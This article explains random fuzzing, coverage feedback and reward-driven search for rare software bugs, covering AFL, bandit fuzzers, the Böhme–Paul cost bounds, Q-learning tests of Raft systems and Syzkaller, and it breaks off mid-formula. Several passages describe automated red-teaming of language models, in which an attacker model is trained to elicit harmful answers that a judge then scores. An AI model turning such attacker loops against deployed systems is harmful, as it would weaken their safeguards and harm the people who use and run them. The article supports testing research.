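# Reward-driven search and random fuzzing for rare failures in large software, and what the comparison implies for automated red-teaming of language models

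## What are fuzzing, reward-driven search and automated red-teaming?

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on very large numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks each run for a crash or some other failure. The name comes from a 1988 class project at the University of Wisconsin, in which Barton Miller's group fed random data to Unix utilities and crashed between 25 and 33 percent of them. Strictly random fuzzing doesn't use the results of earlier tests, whereas reward-driven search gives every test a numerical score and learns from the scores which tests to try next. Automated red-teaming applies bulk testing to language models, the systems behind chatbots. One program writes thousands of prompts, a model answers them, and another program checks the answers for behaviour that the developers do not want. The program or model being tested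 is called the target.

### One fuzzing run, step by step

The utility djpeg, for example, is a small program that decodes JPEG images. To fuzz it at random, a tester supplies a starting file, known as a seed. The fuzzer copies the seed and mutates the copy, for instance by flipping a few bits, overwriting a byte or deleting a block. It then runs djpeg on the altered file. If djpeg crashes, the fuzzer saves the file so that a programmer can reproduce the fault. If not, it discards the file and starts again from the seed, often hundreds of times a second.

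The oracle is whatever determines whether a test has failed, which here is a simple crash detector. The hit rate is the share of tests that trigger a failure, and the throughput is the number of tests per unit of time or money. Random fuzzing relies on high throughput to make up for a low hit rate.

Random fuzzing works poorly when the target accepts only highly structured files. In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Michał Zalewski describes giving his fuzzer AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) a seed file that contained only the word "hello" and running it on djpeg, a JPEG decoder that rejects any file that does not begin with two particular bytes. A fuzzer that set both bytes at random would pass this check about once in 65,536 tries, and a valid image needs dozens of further bytes in the right places. Zalewski called a traditional fuzzer's chance of producing one "astronomically low", but AFL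 did so after about six hours on an eight-core machine.

It did this through coverage feedback, a record of which parts of the program's code each input causes to run. Within a millisecond or so, AFL had changed the first byte of "hello" to the correct value. djpeg still rejected the file but took a slightly different route through its code, so AFL kept the file as a new seed. Mutating that file soon gave the correct second byte. Guessing one byte at a time takes about 256 tries per byte, or 512 for two, while guessing both together takes 65,536. After several hundred generations of files and several hundred million runs in Zalewski's experiment, AFL, which had no built-in knowledge of image formats, had produced a blank grey picture 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

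AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old design document for AFL that its successor project still hosts, describes how AFL adds a few instructions at every branch point of the program to record which branch point followed which. Each such pair is an edge. A run through points A, B, C, D, E therefore differs from a run through A, B, D, C, E, even though both visit the same points. AFL also counts, in coarse bands, how often a run crosses each edge, so going from one crossing to two registers as new behaviour, while going from 47 to 48 does not. AFL adds an input to its queue of seeds if the input produces a new edge or a new band, and discards it otherwise. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) gives the same loop as the general pattern for this type of fuzzing, usually called coverage-guided fuzzing: pick a seed, mutate it, run the program on it, and keep the mutated input if it reached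 new code.

How much the feedback adds depends on the starting point. AFL's developer compared blind fuzzing with AFL's method on GNU patch, a utility that applies edits to text files. The first experiment started from a dummy text file that exercised 163 edges. Over a comparable number of cycles, blind fuzzing reached 265 edges and AFL's full method reached 2,597. A separate experiment started from a valid patch file and used only simple sequential mutations. Blind fuzzing reached 1,409 edges and found no crashes, while AFL's method reached 2,040 and found one. AFL's advantage fell from nearly tenfold to less than 1.5 times, but the seed and the mutations both changed, so their effects can't be separated. The results also cover only one program, were measured by the tool's own developer, and mostly count code reached rather than bugs found.

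### From feedback to reward

Reinforcement learning puts this kind of trial and error into a general form. In the account that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives, an agent interacts with an environment one step at a time. At each step the agent is in some state *s*, chooses an action *a*, and receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), which is a number. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

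V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Because the sum includes rewards from later steps, an action that earns nothing now can still be good if it leads to a state where rewards are available. Writing the first correct byte of a JPEG header is one example. *DeepGo* (2025) treats the fuzzer as the agent, the path an input takes through the program as the state, and a move from one path to another as a change of state.

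The simplest case is the bandit, in which the state never changes and the agent chooses among a fixed set of actions, or arms. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a player facing a row of them has to find out which pays best while spending money on every pull. In fuzzing, the arms are often seeds. Suppose seed A has led to new coverage in 3 of 10 tries and seed B in 0 of 1. Murphy describes a standard Bayesian method for arms that either succeed or fail. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, the estimate for an arm is (successes + 1) / (tries + 2). The estimates are then equal, at 4/12 for A and 1/3 for B. But B has been tried only once, so we would learn far more from another try of B than from another try of A. Trying B for the information is exploration, and going back to the seed with the best results so far is exploitation. A bandit algorithm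 is a rule for dividing tests between the two.

According to *MABFuzz* (2023), most processor fuzzers choose seeds either uniformly at random or greedily by past coverage, and a greedy rule can miss a region of the design that only a neglected seed would reach. The paper's own fuzzer chooses seeds with a bandit algorithm, using newly covered points as the reward. *ReFuzz* (2025) also gives the bandit the total coverage so far as context, because a test that is useful early on may add nothing later. *MobFuzz* (2024) points out that the classic bandit model assumes a constant number of arms with unchanging rewards, whereas a fuzzing campaign keeps adding seeds and the rewards of the old ones change over time.

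All of these fuzzers learn something before they find a crash. A reward given only for crashes would be zero on almost every test, which the literature calls a sparse reward. New coverage is a proxy reward, a score for something easier to observe than the failure itself. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes one fuzzer that combines a reward for discovering vulnerabilities with one for coverage, and another that adds a reward for reaching rarely reached code and penalises invalid inputs.

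AFL is only partly random. Its documentation describes it as a "brute-force fuzzer" joined to a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps and varies its successful candidates. AFL mutates inputs blindly and uses feedback only to choose which inputs to keep. "Random" and "reward-driven" are therefore the ends of a scale, with coverage-guided fuzzing in between, and every claim that learning beats random testing depends on where the baseline falls on that scale. For example, a learning fuzzer that reached 2,597 edges on GNU patch would show a nearly tenfold gain over blind mutation but no gain over AFL.

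### What "large" means

People call a target large for at least three reasons, and a target can be large in one respect and small in the others.

A larger program has more places for a fault and more code for a fuzzer to run before it has reached every part once. AFL's design document lists about 1,000 branch points that a fuzzer can discover for the image library giflib, 10,000 for the document parser libxml and 20,000 for the database SQLite.

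Even a very short program can have a huge number of possible inputs, because it can accept very long files. A file of five bytes, the length of "hello", can take about 1.1 trillion forms, and each further byte multiplies that by 256. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) observes that the number of ways to chain mutations together also grows exponentially, so no fuzzer can try them all.

A failure is also harder to find when it is deep, meaning that many steps must go right before the faulty code runs. If ten independent steps each succeed one time in ten, they all succeed together about once in ten billion tries. Coverage feedback helps a great deal, provided that each correct step runs code that earlier tests hadn't reached.

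Zalewski's post gives the example of a single line that compares part of the input with a fixed 14-character password. Fourteen random bytes match it about once in 5 × 10³³ tries. The line checks the whole password at once, so an input with thirteen correct characters produces the same coverage as an input with none, and AFL cannot detect partial progress. A bug behind that line would be extremely rare, even in a ten-line program. A million-line program that crashes on every empty file, however, will fail almost as soon as testing starts. The hit rate is the share of the *generated* inputs that cause a failure, so it depends on the generator as much as on the target. If Zalewski had started with a valid photograph, the first test would have run the code that took AFL six hours to reach.

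### The red-teaming loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) describes the loop that later work still uses as its basic design. An attacker model, itself a language model, writes a test prompt *x*, and the target model answers with *y*. A judge, either a trained classifier or another language model, gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*) for how harmful the answer is. The tester collects the prompts whose answers the judge marks as failures, and their share of all prompts is the attack success rate.

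Their main experiment targeted a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. An attacker that had learned nothing from earlier results generated half a million questions, and 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7 percent, were offensive. That is a very high failure rate by the standards of fuzzing. The chatbot is very large by parameter count, but this count does not match any of the meanings of size given above, because nearly every prompt runs through the same code.

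Attackers, like fuzzers, differ in how much they use feedback. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest approach as generating a large number of attacks and filtering them with the judge. More elaborate systems feed the judge's verdicts back into the attacker. Perez and colleagues tried showing the attacker earlier prompts that had worked, then training it further on them, and finally using reinforcement learning to maximise the expected value of *r*(*x*, *y*). The simplest attackers are more capable than the simplest fuzzers, because a model sampling without any feedback still writes fluent questions on the requested subject rather than flipping random bits. Padmakumar and colleagues call their untrained attacker a strong baseline because its instructions were so detailed.

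Some recent systems resemble fuzzers more closely. *AdversaBench* (2026) applies a set of defined mutations to prompts, to make it easier to tell why a prompt worked, and uses several judges to confirm each failure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the whole task as a search problem, where the goal is both to succeed and to cover distinct categories of threat.

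| Part of the loop | Fuzzing a program | Red-teaming a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Seed files | Instructions or example prompts |
| Source of new tests | Mutations, blind or learned | Attacker model, sometimes with mutations |
| What the target returns | An exit or a crash, often with coverage | A text answer, usually sampled |
| Oracle | Crash detector | Judge |
| Usual score for learning | New coverage | The judge's score |
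| Share of tests that fail | Hit rate | Attack success rate |

Automated red-teaming broadly resembles software testing, but the details differ. A judge has to interpret text, so it can make mistakes that a crash detector cannot. A model also usually samples its answers, so the same prompt may fail on one try and pass on the next, whereas most programs either always crash on a given file or never do. Each prompt therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

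The question is whether reward-driven search finds more rare failures than random fuzzing in large software, and whether any advantage carries over to language models, where failures, scores and rewards work differently. The comparison must count distinct failures, because a thousand variants of one crash are still one bug. It must also give both methods the same money or machine time, because a fuzzer that spends longer choosing each input runs fewer inputs.

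## When should guided search beat random testing in theory?

Guided search should beat random testing when it raises the hit rate by a larger factor than it lowers the throughput. Multiplying hit rate by throughput gives the number of failures per second, and the method with the higher product finds a failure sooner on average. Suppose one input in a million triggers a certain failure and a random fuzzer runs 1,000 tests a second. It needs a million tests on average, which take about 17 minutes. A guided search that runs only 50 tests a second would need more than five and a half hours at the same hit rate. To find the failure sooner than the random fuzzer, it must raise the hit rate more than 20-fold, to better than one in 50,000. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) makes the point that a fuzzer's success depends largely on throughput, so its designers have to build it for speed.

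The 17 minutes is only an average. Chen, Kuo and Merkel show in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* that the number of random tests up to the first failure follows the geometric distribution, which also describes how many coin flips it takes to get heads. The random fuzzer in the example has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing in the first 17 minutes and a 5 percent chance in the first 50. Its hit rate stays constant. A guided search starts without information and improves as it runs, so the time it spends learning is part of its total time. If the search above learned for ten minutes without a hit, it would have less than seven minutes left to match the random fuzzer's average, and it would need a 50-fold improvement instead of a 20-fold one.

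The relative slowdown from guidance also depends on how long the target takes to run. In the example, a random test takes 1 millisecond and a guided test takes 20, so guidance adds 19. If the target took a second to run, the same 19 milliseconds would slow testing by about 2 percent, and the hit rate would have to rise by only about 2 percent to make up for it. Guidance is therefore more likely to be worthwhile for slow targets such as language models, which take far longer to write an answer than djpeg takes to reject a file.

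### Putting a price on guidance

The break-even rule covers a single failure, but a tester usually wants to find many different ones, and hitting the same bug again adds nothing. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) built a model that counts only new discoveries and accounts for the time guidance takes. They were responding to the old puzzle of why partition testing, which divides the possible inputs into classes and tries at least one from each, did little better than picking inputs at random. Duran and Ntafos compared the two methods in 1984 and found that they detected very similar numbers of errors. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the experiments in 1990 with other settings and found partition testing ahead, but not by much.

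The model divides a program's inputs into *k* partitions. Within a partition, either every input triggers the same error or none does. The random tester picks inputs uniformly at random and takes one unit of time per test. The systematic tester picks an unvisited partition uniformly at random and tests one input from it. Each of its tests takes *c* units, including the time spent analysing the program to choose the input. It therefore finds every error after *c* · *k* units. The model also assumes that an input that fails once always fails, which does not hold for a language model's sampled answers.

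Böhme and Paul first ask which tester sooner reaches a given confidence *x*, meaning that the partitions it has visited contain a share *x* of all inputs. If none of those partitions produced an error, the program is correct on at least that share. The systematic tester covers inputs at a steady rate, while the random tester starts fast and slows down as it increasingly lands in partitions it has already visited. With 100 partitions of equal size and *c* = 2, the random tester has covered 55 percent of the inputs after 80 units of time and the systematic tester 40 percent. Both reach 80 percent after 160 units, and from then on the systematic tester leads.

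For partitions of any sizes, Böhme and Paul prove that the systematic tester can reach confidence *x* first only if

c < 1 / (e · x · (1 − x))

where e is about 2.718. The formula holds for confidence levels above about 63 percent. There is a shorter way to derive it than theirs. After *n* random tests, a partition that holds a share *p* of the inputs is still unvisited with a probability of about e^(−np), so on average it adds p · e^(−np) to the share of inputs still missing. This product is largest when p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(e · n). All *k* partitions together therefore leave at most k/(e · n) missing, and the random tester reaches confidence *x* within k/(e · (1 − x)) tests. The systematic tester needs x · k · c units of time. Setting the two times equal cancels *k* and gives the bound.

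In Böhme and Paul's example, a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is 90 percent confidence. The bound is 1/(e · 0.9 · 0.1), or about 4.1, so a systematic test may take at most about 41 milliseconds. The table gives this bound for other confidence levels x, next to the exact break-even ratio of systematic to random test time, −ln(1 − x)/x, for many partitions of equal size.

| Confidence | Highest possible break-even cost, any program | Break-even cost, equal partitions |
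|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 37 | 4.7 |
| 99.99% | about 3,700 | 9.2 |
| 99.9999% | about 370,000 | 13.8 |

The middle column shows how many times as long as a random test a guided test can take before random testing wins on every program. Below that limit, the winner depends on the program. In Böhme and Paul's simulations of four distributions of partition sizes, the actual break-even ratio at 99 percent confidence never exceeded 7, compared with a limit of 37.

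Confidence is also an odd goal for someone looking for rare failures. A tester can cover 99.99 percent of the inputs and still miss every failure that has a one-in-a-million probability. To be sure of reaching such a failure, the tester needs to cover more than 99.9999 percent, and at that level the ceiling rules out almost nothing. The measure also fails for structured formats. Nearly all random strings are invalid XML, so a single random test of an XML reader could achieve 99.9 percent confidence just by being rejected. Böhme and Paul address this by giving both testers the same ability to write valid inputs and measuring confidence over those inputs.

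### Finding the most errors in a fixed time

Böhme and Paul's second goal is closer to bug hunting: to find as many distinct errors as possible before time runs out. Let *T* be the number of random tests that fit into the time, and *q* the share of all inputs that fall in the smallest partition with an error. The systematic tester can then match the random one only if

c ≤ (T / k) · 1 / (1 − (1 − q)^T)

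They apply this to a program with a million possible paths, the rarest of which a random input follows once in 100 million tries. The tester has one hour to run as many different paths as possible, and each new path counts as a discovery. Each random test takes 10 milliseconds. The alternative is symbolic execution, which works out from the code what conditions an input must meet to follow a chosen path. According to the formula, symbolic execution can be worth choosing only if each test takes less than about one second, which is 100 times as long as a random test.

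The figure of 100 follows from the break-even rule. As long as *T* is too small for the random tester to have much chance of finding the rarest path, the formula simplifies to about 1/(k · q). A systematic test hits any given path with a probability of 1/k at the start, here one in a million. A random test hits the rarest path with probability *q*, here one in 100 million. The systematic tester's hit rate on that path is 100 times higher, so it can be 100 times slower and still break even. But most paths are easier to hit at random than the rarest one, so the real break-even slowdown can be much lower.

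The faster method can also change during a run. In another of their examples, a program has 1,000 equal partitions, 15 of which contain errors, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, the random tester has found about eight errors and the systematic tester six. After 1,600 units, both have found 12, and the systematic tester then finds the rest sooner.

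Böhme and Paul therefore propose a hybrid that starts with random testing. It records when each new partition turns up, fits an exponential curve to these times and predicts the wait for the next one. Once the predicted wait is longer than *c*, it switches to systematic testing. With equal partitions, it switches after finding half of them if *c* is 2 and 80 percent if *c* is 5. In the simulations, the hybrid roughly matched or beat the better of its two parts. The proof behind it assumes that *c* is known and constant, that switching takes no time, and that the systematic tester can skip everything the random tester has already found. Real tools would have to spend time on all of this, but the basic strategy of using fast random tests until they stop finding new things, then switching to guided search, is plausible.

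### Does a larger program favour random testing?

An earlier conference version of the paper, Böhme and Paul's *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014), concludes that random testing can be more efficient for all programs above a certain size. For a given confidence, the ceiling on *c* is the same for every program, but larger programs usually take more work to analyse. If this makes *c* grow without limit, *c* will exceed the ceiling at some program size, and random testing will reach that confidence first in every larger program. For example, if *c* rose by one for every 10,000 lines of code, random testing would be the first to reach 90 percent confidence in any program of more than about 41,000 lines.

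But a larger program may also take longer to run, and because *c* is a ratio, it stays the same if analysis time and running time grow in proportion. AFL adds a few instructions at each branch point, so its overhead grows with the amount of code a run executes, much as the running time does. The argument fits symbolic execution better, because the tool must solve the conditions along a whole path, and these can be very hard when the path is long.

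The result also doesn't carry over to finding rare errors. The ceiling for errors found in a fixed time depends on the program, through 1/(k · q). If the rarest error's share of the inputs, q, shrinks faster than the number of partitions, k, grows, the ceiling rises with program size, so guidance can take more time in a larger program and still beat random testing. The 2014 paper states its conclusion about size in general terms, but the journal version limits it to reaching a given confidence.

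In *Random testing*, Arcuri, Iqbal and Briand (2012) studied how the time random testing takes to reach a set of goals, such as branches in the code, grows with the number of goals. As Böhme and Paul summarise the result, random testing scales better than a directed search that works on one goal until it succeeds and only then moves on to the next. Suppose there are 1,000 branches and each random test reaches one of them, all equally likely. Random testing reaches all 1,000 in about 7,500 tests on average, because every test can hit any of the remaining branches. The directed search does better only if it needs fewer than about 7.5 tests per branch, and it never gets past a branch that is impossible to reach.

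This counts against guided search that pursues one goal at a time, which most current fuzzers don't do. AFL keeps an input that reaches any new edge, and a bandit algorithm switches to other seeds when one stops yielding rewards. Both pursue many goals at once, as random testing does.

### A tester that learns

Although Böhme and Paul's systematic tester is worse than any real tool in one way, it has the advantage of never testing the same partition twice. Real tools cannot know the true partitions, so they test some many times and miss others. A real tool that chose partitions the same way would therefore have to spend less time on each test than the bounds suggest.

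The systematic tester, however, visits partitions in random order and doesn't use the errors it finds to choose later tests. If 20 out of 1,000 partitions contain errors, it finds about one every 50 tests throughout, even if all 20 are in the same part of the program. A search that learned which half of the partitions contained all the errors would need only about 25 tests per error, so it would match the systematic tester even if each test took twice as long. Reward-driven search relies on patterns like this. The model doesn't include them, so its bounds do not limit a search that exploits them.

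Even without learning, the systematic tester can be very slow and still match the random tester when errors are rare enough. In one simulation, a few partitions were huge and most of the 1,000 covered less than a millionth of the inputs each. The random tester found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic tester could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many, although at that speed it ran only 100 tests. Böhme and Paul had made small partitions more likely to contain errors, which works against random testing but is also the case that matters most for rare failures.

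*MC2* (Shah, She and colleagues, 2022) analyses a search that learns where to look. The setting is directed fuzzing, in which the tester knows which place in the code to reach and needs an input that gets there. If each test shows only whether an input reached that place, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to *N*, the number of possible inputs. If each query instead shows which of two regions contains more inputs that reach the place, the search can discard half of the candidates each time, so the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of *N*. For the 1.1 trillion possible five-byte files, 40 halvings are enough.

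Real feedback is often wrong. If it points to the worse region with probability *p*, the best possible search needs a number of queries on the order of

log N / (½ − p)²

The divisor is 0.01 at an error rate of 40 percent and 0.0001 at 49 percent, so the search takes 100 times as many queries at the higher rate. As the error rate approaches 50 percent, the feedback becomes random and the advantage disappears. Zalewski's two examples show both extremes. Coverage feedback guided AFL through the JPEG header byte by byte, but it didn't help with the 14-character password.

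The logarithm therefore describes how much good feedback would help, but a tester still has to obtain that feedback. Shah and colleagues estimate which region is better by running a sample of inputs and measuring how close each came to satisfying the conditions on the path to the target. They cannot guarantee an error rate for arbitrary programs, though their fuzzer beat other directed fuzzers on real ones. Their fuzzer is also given its target in advance, which isn't possible when looking for unknown bugs.

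### The exponential cost of the next bug

Testers can add machines instead of improving a fuzzer's guidance. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested this approach by running AFL and LibFuzzer, a fuzzer developed at Google, on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four CPU years. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of bugs, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of additional bugs. On a set of 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, a straight line relating extra bugs to doublings explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

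Finding the same bugs again was much easier than finding new ones. With 512 machines, LibFuzzer took less than a minute to produce the crashes that had taken one machine almost six hours. Böhme and Falk illustrate the difference with a hypothetical case in which Google has stopped finding new bugs on 25,000 machines. It moves to 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five new critical bugs. After it fixes them, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most about five more in a month.

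Their explanation is that bugs differ enormously in how likely a test is to trigger them. If each test has probability *p* of triggering a bug, a fuzzer will probably find that bug within about 1/*p* tests. Suppose we sort bugs into bands by probability, with one band from one in a million to one in two million, the next from one in two million to one in four million, and so on, and that each band holds the same number of bugs. Each doubling of the number of tests then brings the same number of new bugs within reach. The law fails if all bugs are equally likely or if only one is left. In those cases, doubling the machines roughly doubles the chance of finding something, until that chance is close to certainty.

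The evidence for the law is better for code coverage than for bugs. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so each run could contribute only one bug, and the bug counts combine results from many programs. They don't show how hard the tenth bug in one large program is to find compared with the first. The coverage figures come from individual programs, and in most of them the returns fell off at least as quickly as the law predicts. Böhme and Falk also simulated thousands of machines by dividing the time stamps of their recorded runs by the number of machines, as if all machines shared every discovery instantly. Real machines would do worse, so this method underestimates how many are needed.

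In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. The sessions found bugs at a high rate early on, because many bugs predated the fuzzing. The rate then fell, while code coverage kept rising. Because these projects were constantly fixing bugs and adding code, the decline does not measure how much effort the next bug would take to find in a program that didn't change.

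Böhme and Falk conclude that fuzzers need to become smarter, because adding machines helps so little. Their results are a good reason to try better guidance, but they don't show that it works, since the study tested no reward-driven fuzzer. AFL and LibFuzzer were already coverage-guided, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially even with coverage feedback. In a small preliminary experiment, coverage-guided fuzzers that shared their seeds gained much more from extra machines than blind ones did, but each new branch still required exponentially more machines.

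The same could happen to reward-driven search. If it made every bug 16 times as likely to be found in each test without lowering throughput, it would find as many extra bugs as doubling the number of machines four times, but the next bug would then be just as hard to find as before. To change this, it would have to raise the odds of finding rare bugs by a larger factor than the odds of finding common ones, even though rare bugs give it the fewest rewards to learn from.

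## How does reward-driven fuzzing work, and what has it found in large software?

Most reward-driven fuzzers are rewarded for reaching new code or something similar, because a reward for bugs alone would be too sparse. With only that reward, a fuzzer would have nothing to learn from until it found its first bug, so it would choose at random until then. Borgarelli, Enea and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Augmentation in Reinforcement Learning for Testing Distributed Systems*, therefore treat the choice of a substitute reward as the main technical difficulty.

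Crashes remain a poor reward even after the fuzzer has found some. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *SYZVEGAS* that mutating an input that caused a crash tends to cause the same crash, so a fuzzer could keep collecting reward from a single bug. Fuzzers find new coverage much more often than crashes, and a test can trigger a bug only by running the code that contains it.

*Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing*, by Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh, and *FuzzerGym*, by Drozd and Wagner, both from 2018, were among the first works to apply deep reinforcement learning to fuzzing. In each, a neural network chose how to mutate the input and received a reward based on code coverage. *CovRL* (Eom, Jeong and Kwon, 2024) describes a weakness in several early fuzzers of this kind, which calculated the reward by dividing the current input's coverage by the total coverage so far. If the fuzzer has reached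 10,000 edges, an input that crosses 4,000 familiar edges gets a reward of 0.4, while one that crosses 1,000 edges, 50 of them new, gets only about 0.1. The fuzzer therefore learns to repeat what it has already done. Later designs avoid this by giving less reward for anything the fuzzer has seen many times.

### A shrinking bonus and intermediate goals

Borgarelli and colleagues tested three distributed systems, in which several machines hold copies of the same data and must agree on every change, even if some crash or lose contact. RedisRaft and Etcd use the Raft protocol, in which the machines elect a leader for a numbered term and the leader adds entries to a log that the others copy. An entry is committed once a majority of the machines have it. RSL, which runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, uses a variant of an older protocol, Paxos. RSL was built for Windows, so the team wrote its own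 version for Linux.

RedisRaft has about 10,000 lines of code and the Etcd library about 7,000, so neither is large by that measure. Their bugs are hard to find because triggering them can take a specific sequence of events. For example, a fault may appear only if one machine crashes just after an election and then rejoins with an outdated log.

Each test is an episode of 25 or 50 steps on a system of three machines. At each step, the agent decides which machines can exchange messages, crashes or restarts one of them, or sends the system a new request. Random search picks from the same actions uniformly at random. The learning agent sees a simplified description of the system's state, which includes each machine's role and log but not its identity. The description must be simple enough that states recur and the agent can apply what it has learned, but detailed enough that the same action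 in the same state has predictable results.

The agent uses a form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of values Q(s, a), one for each action *a* in each state *s*. Each value estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action. When an action leads from *s* to a new state *s′* and earns a reward *r*, ordinary Q-learning updates the table like this:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

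The learning rate α determines how far one result shifts the estimate, and the discount γ, here 0.95, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers all actions *a′* available in the new state. The agent takes the action with the highest value 95 percent of the time and a random action otherwise.

Borgarelli and colleagues set the reward to 1/k the *k*th time the agent takes an action in a given state. A new action earns 1, the second try earns one half, and the hundredth earns 0.01. They also replace the sum with a maximum:

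Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · max[ r, γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Suppose an agent can choose between two routes of ten steps. It has taken every step on route A four times before, so each is worth 0.2. It has taken the first nine steps on route B 99 times before, so each is worth 0.01, but the tenth is new and worth 1. With the sum, route A is worth about 1.6 and route B about 0.7, so the agent repeats route A. With the maximum, route A is worth 0.2 and route B 0.63, so the agent takes route B towards the new state. The sum is the right rule for collecting as much reward as possible, but in testing the reward is only a means of reaching new states.

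Theorists have proved that similar bonuses, summed in the usual way, eventually lead an agent through the whole state space. But the number of episodes required grows as a fifth-degree polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, so doubling both could require up to 32 times as many episodes. Borgarelli and colleagues consider this impractical for real systems, and they found that such methods performed poorly in tests with limited time.

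A novelty bonus spreads the search widely, but the search may never reach the part of the system a developer wants to test. Developers can guide it with waypoints, which are intermediate goals they write from their knowledge of the protocol, such as "there is a leader" or "one machine has reached term 2". The agent keeps a separate table for each waypoint and earns a reward of 2 for progressing to a later one, twice the largest novelty bonus.

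One goal in RedisRaft was a state in which two machines differed by three committed entries. When Borgarelli and colleagues gave the agent only this goal, it reached an average of 264 distinct states after meeting the goal, compared with 102 for random search. Adding one waypoint, a gap of one entry between two logs, raised the agent's average to 18,309. Without the waypoint, the agent hardly ever reached the rewarded goal, so the problem of sparse reward returned.

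### Thirteen bugs in three systems

Each run lasted 10,000 episodes or eight hours, whichever came first, and each method had at least ten runs per system. The baselines were random search and an earlier scheme by Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), which penalises each step by the number of times the state it reaches has already been visited. With the novelty bonus alone, the agent reached 21 percent more distinct states than random search in RedisRaft, 16 percent more in Etcd and about three times as many in RSL. With waypoints, it explored significantly more of the chosen region than every other method for 20 of 26 goals. Some of the other six goals may have been easy enough for random search to reach.

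The bug counts follow a different pattern. The table shows the average number of times each bug occurred per run. The waypoint column gives the average for the goal that triggered that bug most often.

| Bug | Random search | Visit penalty | Novelty bonus | Waypoints, best goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedisRaft: RaftRestoreLog | 4,897.5 | 5,056.2 | 6,499.8 | 5,704.6 |
| RedisRaft: HandleBeforeSleep | 7.4 | 15.1 | 13.8 | 23.4 |
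| RedisRaft: ConnIsConnected | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| RedisRaft: RaftAppendEntry | 5.7 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 9.8 |
| RedisRaft: RaftBecomeFollower | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| RedisRaft: RaftApplyEntry | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| RedisRaft: RaftDeleteEntry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| RedisRaft: InconsistentLogs | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| RedisRaft: ReducedLogs | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| RedisRaft: ModifiedLog | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
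| Etcd: IncorrectLogRestore | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Etcd: NilSnapshotPanic | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| RSL: InconsistentLogs | 8.0 | 8.3 | 51.1 | 167.2 |
| **Bugs found** | **11** | **7** | **10** | **13** |

The search with waypoints found all 13 bugs. Five were new: three in RedisRaft, one in Etcd and one in the team's own version of RSL. Random search found 11. Both methods that learned without waypoints reached more states than random search but found fewer bugs. The search with the novelty bonus triggered five bugs more often than random search did, and five less often.

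The lead of 13 to 11 is weaker than it looks. There were nine goals each for RedisRaft and Etcd and eight for RSL, and the waypoint column picks the best of them for each bug. The search with waypoints therefore had eight or nine times as many runs in which to find a bug as random search did. In the table, the two bugs that random search missed occurred only about once in ten runs even with the best goal. If random search triggered such a bug equally often, it would still miss it in ten runs about 35 percent of the time. (The paper's text and table also disagree about which of the two Etcd bugs random search missed.)

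The frequency of the bugs is better evidence for waypoints. Eleven of the 13 bugs occurred most often with waypoints, and the RSL bug occurred 167 times per run compared with 8 for random search, a gap too large to explain by picking the best of eight goals. A bug that occurs more often is much easier to reproduce and fix. But the developers' hints contributed to this result along with the learning, and the experiment doesn't show how random search would do with the same hints.

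### A bandit on the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code, a vast number of possible inputs and many bugs that depend on what earlier tests did. Syzkaller, Google's fuzzer for operating-system kernels, tests it with short programs made up of system calls, the requests ordinary software makes to the kernel to open a file or send data. Syzkaller divides its time among three tasks. Generation writes a new program from templates, mutation alters a program that reached new code earlier, and triage checks that a promising program works reliably and shortens it before adding it to the seeds.

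By default, Syzkaller does any waiting triage first, then mutates each new seed 100 times, and otherwise generates one program for every 99 mutations. Wang and colleagues found that these fixed rules wasted time. Many seeds were not mutated at all in six hours because the fuzzer was still completing the required 100 mutations of other seeds. The best task also changed during a run. On the full kernel, a version that only generated programs was well ahead of the default in the first hour but behind it after four.

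SyzVegas replaces both rules with bandits. One chooses among the three tasks, and when it picks mutation, another chooses the seed. The reward for generating a program is

reward = c · (T / C) − t

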